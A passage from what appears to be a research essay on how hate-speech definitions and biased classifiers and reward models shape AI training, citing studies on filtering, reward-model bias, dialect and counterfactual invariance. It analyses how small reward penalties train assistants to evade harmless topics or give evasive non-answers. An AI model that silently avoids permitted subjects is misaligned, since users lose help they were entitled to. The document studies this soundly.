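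Model rankings based on Perspective are also fragile. The order of 37 models changed when researchers rescored their outputs with a later version of Perspective. Classifiers trained to imitate Perspective can continue the circularity after Perspective shuts down.

### Remove, keep or mark

The best argument for filtering is that models reproduce what is in their training text. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) tested this on small models by removing every toxic sentence, 3.39% of the total. Bias fell significantly and performance fell slightly. Removing the same number of non-toxic sentences hurt performance equally but reduced bias less, so the drop in bias came from removing toxicity and not just from having less text. Having a language model rewrite the toxic sentences instead gave slightly better performance but only a small reduction in bias.

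The argument against filtering is that a model may need training on abuse to recognise it. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), filtering made a model less likely to write toxic text but worse at identifying it, a serious drawback if the model is to moderate posts. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues trained models with one billion parameters on different proportions of toxic text. More toxic text made the models more toxic at first, but made the toxicity easier to suppress afterwards, with less damage to other abilities. One of their two tests was RealToxicityPrompts, whose standard measures use Perspective's scores, so human ratings would be a useful check.

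Developers can also keep toxic text and mark it, so that the model can learn what abuse looks like without treating it as ordinary writing. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) describes adding toxicity scores or plain-language instructions to the training samples. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), the developers insert a special marker at random points in unsafe passages. When the finished model generates text, their software avoids continuations that are likely to produce the marker.

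Marking passages doesn't prevent false positives, because a classifier still chooses which ones to mark. If it misjudges a harmless sentence about gay people, the sentence stays in the training text with a warning attached, and the model may learn that the subject itself is unsafe. That could be worse than losing the sentence. But developers can correct the marks later if they find a bias. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) also left room for later correction in a Hindi collection by moving the 498,892 most toxic documents, 0.6% of the total, to a separate file instead of deleting them.

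A high threshold seems better for a developer who does filter, because it removes the worst text and little else. Welbl and colleagues had to discard most of C4 to reach their lowest toxicity scores. The developer should also publish removal rates for each group. *Dolma* (2024) reports a similar check, measuring how often its classifier flagged comments in the English of different countries.

### The five test sentences

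The table shows what would happen if each sentence were a separate page and the classifier applied Perspective's definition correctly. The harmless sentences are invented, and each contains "sex" or "nude", which are both on the C4 list.

| Group | "[group] are disgusting": C4 word list | "[group] are disgusting": classifier | Harmless sentence that the word list removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | kept | removed | "The clinic advises women on safe sex." |
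| White men | kept | removed | "Two white men pose nude in the painting." |
| Black children | kept | removed | "Few Black children received sex education." |
| Immigrants | kept | removed | "Immigrants must state their sex on the form." |
| Chess players | kept | probably removed | "The club admits chess players of either sex." |

The word list keeps all five insults because none of them contains a listed word. A real classifier would probably keep most of the harmless sentences in the table. It would probably remove others, such as "Nobody should call immigrants disgusting", because Perspective usually flagged this kind of counter-speech in HateCheck.

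## Reward models and written rules for AI assistants

A language model trained only on web text will continue insults as well as harmless text. To turn it into an assistant, developers have it write answers, score them, and adjust the model so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. The score usually comes from a *reward model*, a language model adapted to output a single number for a prompt and an answer. This stage comes after the training data has been filtered, and it changes the model's answers directly. If the reward model scores harmless mentions of gay people as slightly hateful, the assistant learns to avoid mentioning them.

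### How a definition reaches the score

In the older approach, human raters compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, following guidelines on what counts against an answer. The reward model learns to predict their choices. OpenAI intended the first draft of its *Model Spec* (2024), a document on how its models should behave, partly as guidelines for researchers and data labellers who were producing such comparisons.

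With this method, the reward model receives only the winning and losing answers, not the text of the hate speech definition. If a rater rejects an answer that calls immigrants lazy, the rejection doesn't record whether the answer broke the rule on hateful content, was rude or got its facts wrong. If most of the rejected answers in the data mention immigrants and few of the winning ones do, the reward model may give a low score to any answer that mentions them.

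Developers can instead write down the rules and have a model score each answer against them. An early example is Sparrow, a research chatbot from DeepMind in 2022. Raters tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule, such as one against stereotypes and harmful generalisations about groups, and recorded whether they succeeded. A model trained on those verdicts estimated how likely each new answer was to break a rule, and DeepMind combined this estimate with an ordinary preference score. Sparrow learned to follow its rules, but DeepMind found that it could still show biases between groups across many answers.

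OpenAI's rule-based rewards of 2024 relied less on human verdicts. A language model checked each answer against short propositions, such as whether it contained an apology or passed judgment on the user. OpenAI then added the weighted results to the reward model's score:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) + Σᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, φᵢ is how well the answer fits proposition *i*, and wᵢ is that proposition's weight. A developer can change a rule by editing the propositions and weights, without paying for new human comparisons.

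Anthropic also uses a written document, a constitution that states the values it wants its model Claude to have. The company uses it to produce training examples and to rank responses, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026).

Written rules are easier to inspect than raters' habits, but the model that scores answers can still misapply them. Wang and Song found that some models miss more insults to women than to other groups. If a developer scored answers with one of these models, the assistant would lose fewer points for insulting women than for insulting Muslims, even under a rule that protects both.

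### How a small penalty becomes a habit

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning scores into preferences. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gives it in the form used for assistants. The probability that a rater prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 50% if the scores are equal and 57% if y₁'s score is 0.3 higher. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

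The developer then trains the assistant to earn high scores without moving too far from the model it started as, which is written π_ref. The usual goal is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where KL measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the price of moving. The solution is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

An answer's new probability is thus its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. For two answers to the same prompt, the odds become

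π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x) = [π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] × exp([r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]/β)

In an invented example, a user asks a model for a film to watch. The model has two equally good and equally likely answers, and one recommends a romance about two men. A scoring model wrongly gives that answer a 0.3 probability of being hateful, and the developer subtracts this from its reward. With β = 0.1, the odds of the answer change by a factor of exp(−0.3/0.1) = exp(−3), or about 0.05. The model then recommends the romance about one time in 21, down from one in two.

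The same mistake would have done less harm in a moderation system. If the threshold is 0.5, a post that wrongly scores 0.3 still stays up. Training has no threshold, so every small error affects the assistant. Training also exaggerates weak preferences. A lead of 0.3 means that raters would choose the other film only 57% of the time, but the trained assistant recommends it 95% of the time. Because the assistant doesn't refuse the request, the user has nothing to complain about and no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

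The effect is strongest where mentioning a group is optional. If the user asks for a film about a gay couple, every good answer carries the same penalty, so the penalty doesn't change which one the assistant gives. But an evasive answer that recommends no film avoids the penalty and becomes about 20 times as likely as before, relative to the good answers.

The twentyfold figure is an illustration rather than a forecast, because developers usually stop training before it reaches this optimum and because a suitable β depends on the scale of the scores.

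### What the developers' rules say

OpenAI's original guideline on hate, listed as a default behaviour in *Introducing the Model Spec*, was "Encourage fairness and kindness, and discourage hate." The guideline names no groups. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists two separate platform rules from the February 2025 version, "Avoid hateful content directed at protected groups" and "Don't engage in abuse".

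This is close to the division between hate and harassment in OpenAI's moderation service. Under the 2024 wording, an assistant should discourage hatred of anyone, including chess players, while the 2025 wording leaves hatred of chess players to the abuse rule, if any rule covers it. The phrase "protected groups" doesn't specify which groups are protected. The eight characteristics in the moderation service are the obvious guide, and they would make the rule symmetric. A rater or scoring model that took "protected groups" to mean minorities would apply the same rule asymmetrically.

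In March 2026, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* still described the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour.

Anthropic relies more on principles. Azar reports that the 2026 constitution moved from rigid rules towards reasoning from principles, while keeping some hard constraints, such as those on help with biological weapons. Principles can handle cases that nobody thought to list, such as an insult to Black children. But they leave more to the model's judgment, including whether contempt for white men is as bad as contempt for Black men. *Claude's Constitution* says that it directly shapes Claude's behaviour and takes precedence over other guidance, but warns that the behaviour may not always match it.

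In July 2025 President Trump signed an order on "woke AI" that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. OpenAI's wording on protected groups predates the order by five months. It is unclear whether the order influenced later revisions. OpenAI would have had little reason to rewrite this rule in response, because the order covers only government purchases and a symmetric rule against hateful content is easy to reconcile with neutrality. An explicitly asymmetric rule would have been harder to defend to a federal customer.

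Other developers can adopt OpenAI's or Anthropic's wording. OpenAI placed the February 2025 version of its Model Spec in the public domain, as announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, and Anthropic released its constitution on the same terms.

### The words that score lowest

Reward models are easier to study than assistants in one respect, because a researcher can give them any answer and read the score. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten openly available reward models score every entry in their vocabularies as a reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each vocabulary has between about 128,000 and 256,000 entries, including words, parts of words and scraps of computer code.

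Words such as "love", "wonder" and "freedom" scored highest. One small model scored "blacks" near the bottom, among "killers", "massacres" and several slurs. Another model from the same developer scored "homosexuals" below "jihadists" and nearly all the computer code.

Neither word is a sensible answer to the question, so a low score doesn't prove bias. "Blacks" is also a noun that many writers avoid and hostile ones use freely. A search for the worst answers of two or three entries gives better evidence. For one model, "Jews" appeared in some of the lowest-scoring answers to both the question about the greatest thing ever and the question about the worst thing ever. A low score is right when the question is about the worst thing, because the reply would be antisemitic, but wrong when it is about the greatest thing, because the reply is odd but friendly. The reward model seems to have penalised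 the word itself, much as early versions of Perspective did with "gay".

Christian and colleagues also compared the models with people. They used data from EloEverything, a website whose visitors choose between pairs of items taken from Wikipedia, and had the reward models score the same items, of which there were more than 7,000:

| Item | Rank given by people | Average rank given by reward models |
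|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Electronics | 78 | 3,966 |
| Black people | about 203 | 6,591 |

The site's 12,515 users were not a representative sample, and the models differed from them on many subjects, including electronics, which no one trains a reward model to avoid. Part of the gap for Black people may therefore have nothing to do with rules on hate. But it is one of the largest gaps in the data, and it resembles the gap for sex, another subject that safety training teaches models to treat with caution.

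Christian and colleagues suggest that training for harmlessness caused the bias, because the rejected answers in the safety data may mention these groups unusually often. This is plausible, since a similar imbalance biased Perspective, but they didn't test it. They also found that a reward model's scores depend partly on the language model it was built from, so some of the bias may predate the safety training.

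### "I am a woman"

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, trained their own reward models so that they could look for the source of a bias. They trained one from Llama 2 7B on pairs of comments from a Reddit legal advice forum, counting the comment with more upvotes as the better one. They then put a short statement of identity in front of an answer and compared it with the same answer preceded by a different statement or none.

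| Version A | Version B | How often A won |
|---|---|---|
| "I am a woman." | no statement | 98.8% |
| "I am a man." | no statement | 93.0% |
| "I am a woman." | "I am a man." | 90.5% |
| "I am black." | "I am white." | 79.4% |

An unbiased model would give about 50% in every row. However, these figures measure how often a statement won, not by how much. If a reward model added a hundredth of a point for "I am a woman", that statement would win every comparison in the first row, but the bias would hardly matter when one answer was clearly better.

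Kumar and colleagues also compared answers of different quality. With nothing added to the answers, the reward model's ranking matched the upvotes 79% of the time. Adding "I am a woman" to only the worse answer reversed the ranking of many pairs, and the match rate fell to 61%.

The favoured groups changed with the training data. On all four Reddit forums in the study, a statement of identity generally helped an answer, and women did better than men. On an Anthropic dataset of machine-written answers, those without a statement usually won, and "I am white" tended to beat "I am black". Kumar and colleagues think that a human-sounding statement looked out of place in the machine-written answers. That would explain why answers without a statement usually won, but not why one race did better than the other.

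Before this training, each language model had its own pattern of preferences, and the patterns became similar once the models had learned from the same Reddit data. This is good evidence that the bias came mostly from the preference data. Adding randomly chosen statements to the training examples greatly reduced the effect of such statements on accuracy, with little loss of performance on ordinary answers. Adding statements about race also helped somewhat with gender, and vice versa.

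The test is artificial, because few people begin legal advice by stating their sex. It also concerns who appears to be speaking, whereas a list of protected groups covers the targets of attacks, so a developer could apply the list perfectly and still have a model with this bias.

### African American English

Dialect raises the same difficulty for reward models as it did for human annotators. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts from a standard benchmark, each with a better and a worse answer. They translated the prompts and answers into African American English, using rules checked by speakers of the dialect, and measured how often each model still scored the better answer higher.

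Accuracy fell for all 17 models, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. Some of the new mistakes concerned safety. When the prompt asked for the PIN of a partner's phone, one model correctly scored a refusal above an answer that supplied a number, but after translation it scored the answer with the number higher.

The models also generally gave lower scores to the translated answers. But on 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, mostly tweets, six models scored the mainstream version significantly higher, nine scored the African American English version higher, and two showed no clear difference. These scores may be less meaningful because the tweets had no prompts and were unlike an assistant's usual answers. Strange spelling may partly explain the lower scores for the translations, since speakers of the dialect had rated the naturalness of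 one set of translation rules at only 3 out of 5.

When the prompt was in African American English, all 17 models also scored an answer in mainstream English above the same answer translated into African American English. Training on such scores would push an assistant to answer in mainstream English whichever dialect the user wrote in. Mire and colleagues see this as steering people away from their own dialect, but some users may prefer answers in mainstream English. In a study the paper cites, speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that didn't. The loss of accuracy is easier to condemn, because no user benefits when a reward model confuses a safe answer with an unsafe one.

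### One answer under two prompts

Christian, Kumar, Mire and their colleagues examined scores, but not the assistants that training on those scores would produce. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined both in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a person was Black or white, or female or male. A language model then labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer. For example, it should affect the answer to a request to name notable female filmmakers, but not to a request for cooking instructions. The model labelled 1,737 of the pairs as ones where the difference should not affect the answer.

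For these pairs, the researchers had a model write 16 answers to each prompt. They kept only the answers with no racial or gendered words that would need swapping, and scored each one under both the prompt it was written for and the other prompt in the pair. The answer's wording was identical both times, so any difference in score came from the prompt.

| How much higher the same answer scored | White prompt over Black prompt | Male prompt over female prompt |
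|---|---|---|
| All answers | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Answers written for the white or male prompt | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Answers written for the Black or female prompt | 0.15 | 0.09 |

Demir and colleagues split these gaps into two parts. The first is a constant advantage for white and male prompts, which is the average of the last two rows, about 0.24 for both race and gender. The second is a bonus that an answer earned under the prompt it was written for. It is half the difference between the two rows, which is 0.09 for race ((0.33 − 0.15)/2) and about 0.15 for gender ((0.38 − 0.09)/2).

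The constant advantage looks like the more serious bias, but it has no effect on this kind of training. Take two invented answers of equal quality to a question about cooking rice, A written for the white user and B for the Black user, with scores that reproduce the gaps for race:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| White user's prompt | 5.33 | 5.24 | 5.285 |
| Black user's prompt | 5.00 | 5.09 | 5.045 |

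Training compares answers to the same prompt. Under the white user's prompt, A is 0.045 above the average and B is 0.045 below it. Under the Black user's prompt, these positions are reversed. The 0.24 cancels because it raised both answers in the top row equally. Likewise, in the formula for the optimum, adding a constant c(x) to every score for prompt x multiplies every answer's weight by exp(c(x)/β), and this common factor cancels when the weights are scaled to add up to 1.

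The bonus remains because it changes the order of the answers within each row. The assistant learns to give A to the white user and B to the Black user, even though both asked the same question. If β is 0.1 and the scores are unscaled, a lead of 0.09 multiplies the odds of the tailored answer by about 2.5, and a lead of 0.15 multiplies them by about 4.5.

The constant advantage could still do harm in other uses of the scores. If a developer used them to compare how well an assistant serves different users, the assistant would appear to serve Black users and women worse even if it gave everyone identical answers. If the developer kept only the highest-scoring conversations as training data, it would discard more of the conversations that mention Black people.

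Demir and colleagues then trained a small assistant on these scores. They had first fine-tuned it on 10,000 prompts that didn't mention anyone's demographics, after which it treated the paired prompts almost alike. Ordinary training made its answers more helpful but widened the gap between groups on a test of yes-or-no decisions. Three language models also rated the written answers. By their ratings, training had made the assistant less even-handed in its advice, its tone and the ability it assumed in the user, and more likely to comment on race or gender without being asked.

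Critics of "woke AI" complain about unrequested comments like these. In this case the comments came from a general reward model and no written rule called for them, so editing a policy on hateful content would probably do little to remove them.

One remedy was to average an answer's scores under the two prompts. This reduced stereotypes and differences in tone and substance, but it doesn't penalise a gap between the two scores, so an answer that scores 10 and 2 (an average of 6) beats one that scores 5 under both. The method also led the assistant to add whole paragraphs of demographic commentary. A better method took the answers written for one group, swapped any racial or gendered words, and compared them with the other group's answers under a single prompt. The constant advantage then cancels out, and the developer can penalise any remaining gap. This gave the best written answers, but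 every method only slowed the growth of the bias.

The experiment covered only one reward model, one assistant with four billion parameters, two races and two genders, so the sizes of the gaps may not carry over to commercial assistants. The mechanism should carry over wherever a reward model scores tailored answers more highly. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in images. When images were optimised for two common reward models, more than 80% of the Black people in them became people whom a classifier labelled white.

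### Is the definition to blame?

The biases do not consistently favour or disfavour minorities. "Black people" ranked low as an answer, "I am black" raised an answer's score on Reddit data but lowered it on Anthropic's, and identical answers scored lower when the prompt mentioned a Black person. A reward model that had learned an asymmetric definition of hate speech would penalise attacks on Black people more heavily, but that wouldn't explain why it scored a recipe lower when the user was Black.

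Elle compared the scores of seven reward models with the answers that Americans gave in opinion surveys. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but the groups they matched best were largely the same, notably Southerners and people with less formal education. This doesn't fit the idea that reward models simply reflect the views of educated liberals. However, the method may have favoured groups whose opinions were evenly divided, because Elle turned the scores into percentages for each possible answer, and scores that are close together produce nearly equal percentages. On tests of stereotypes, such as a question about whether a Muslim or a Christian was more likely to have planted a bomb, the seven models showed different biases.

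Kumar and colleagues came closest to isolating a cause, because they trained the same language model on several datasets and found different biases. But the datasets differed in many ways, including who wrote the answers, what the questions were about and how people expressed their preferences. A test of how the definition of hate speech affects a model would have to keep these fixed. Researchers could give the same pairs of answers to two similar sets of raters, one with a symmetric rule on hateful content and one with an asymmetric rule, and train the same model on each set of choices. They could then swap the groups named in insults, in harmless sentences and in users' descriptions of themselves, and compare the two models' scores. Differences in the scores for insults would show that the definition had affected how the model judges hateful content, while differences for harmless sentences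 or self-descriptions would be side effects.

None of these studies trained the same reward model under two different definitions, so nobody can yet trace the biases to a definition. The preference data as a whole is a more likely cause, at least for statements of identity.

### The five test sentences

The test for an assistant is a request to write "[group] are disgusting", with no reason given. The table shows how OpenAI's two rules of February 2025 apply to this request, assuming that "protected groups" means groups defined by the eight characteristics in OpenAI's moderation service.

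| Group | Hateful content directed at a protected group? | Should the assistant write it? |
|---|---|---|
| Women | yes | no |
| White men | yes | no |
| Black children | probably | probably not |
| Immigrants | unclear | unclear |
| Chess players | no | probably, unless it counts as abuse |

The answer for the sentence about immigrants again depends on whether "nationality" covers them and, if it doesn't, on how broadly the assistant applies the rule against abuse. The user's reason for the request could change any of these answers. A teacher might want the sentence about women for a lesson on prejudice, and a researcher might want all five sentences to test a classifier.
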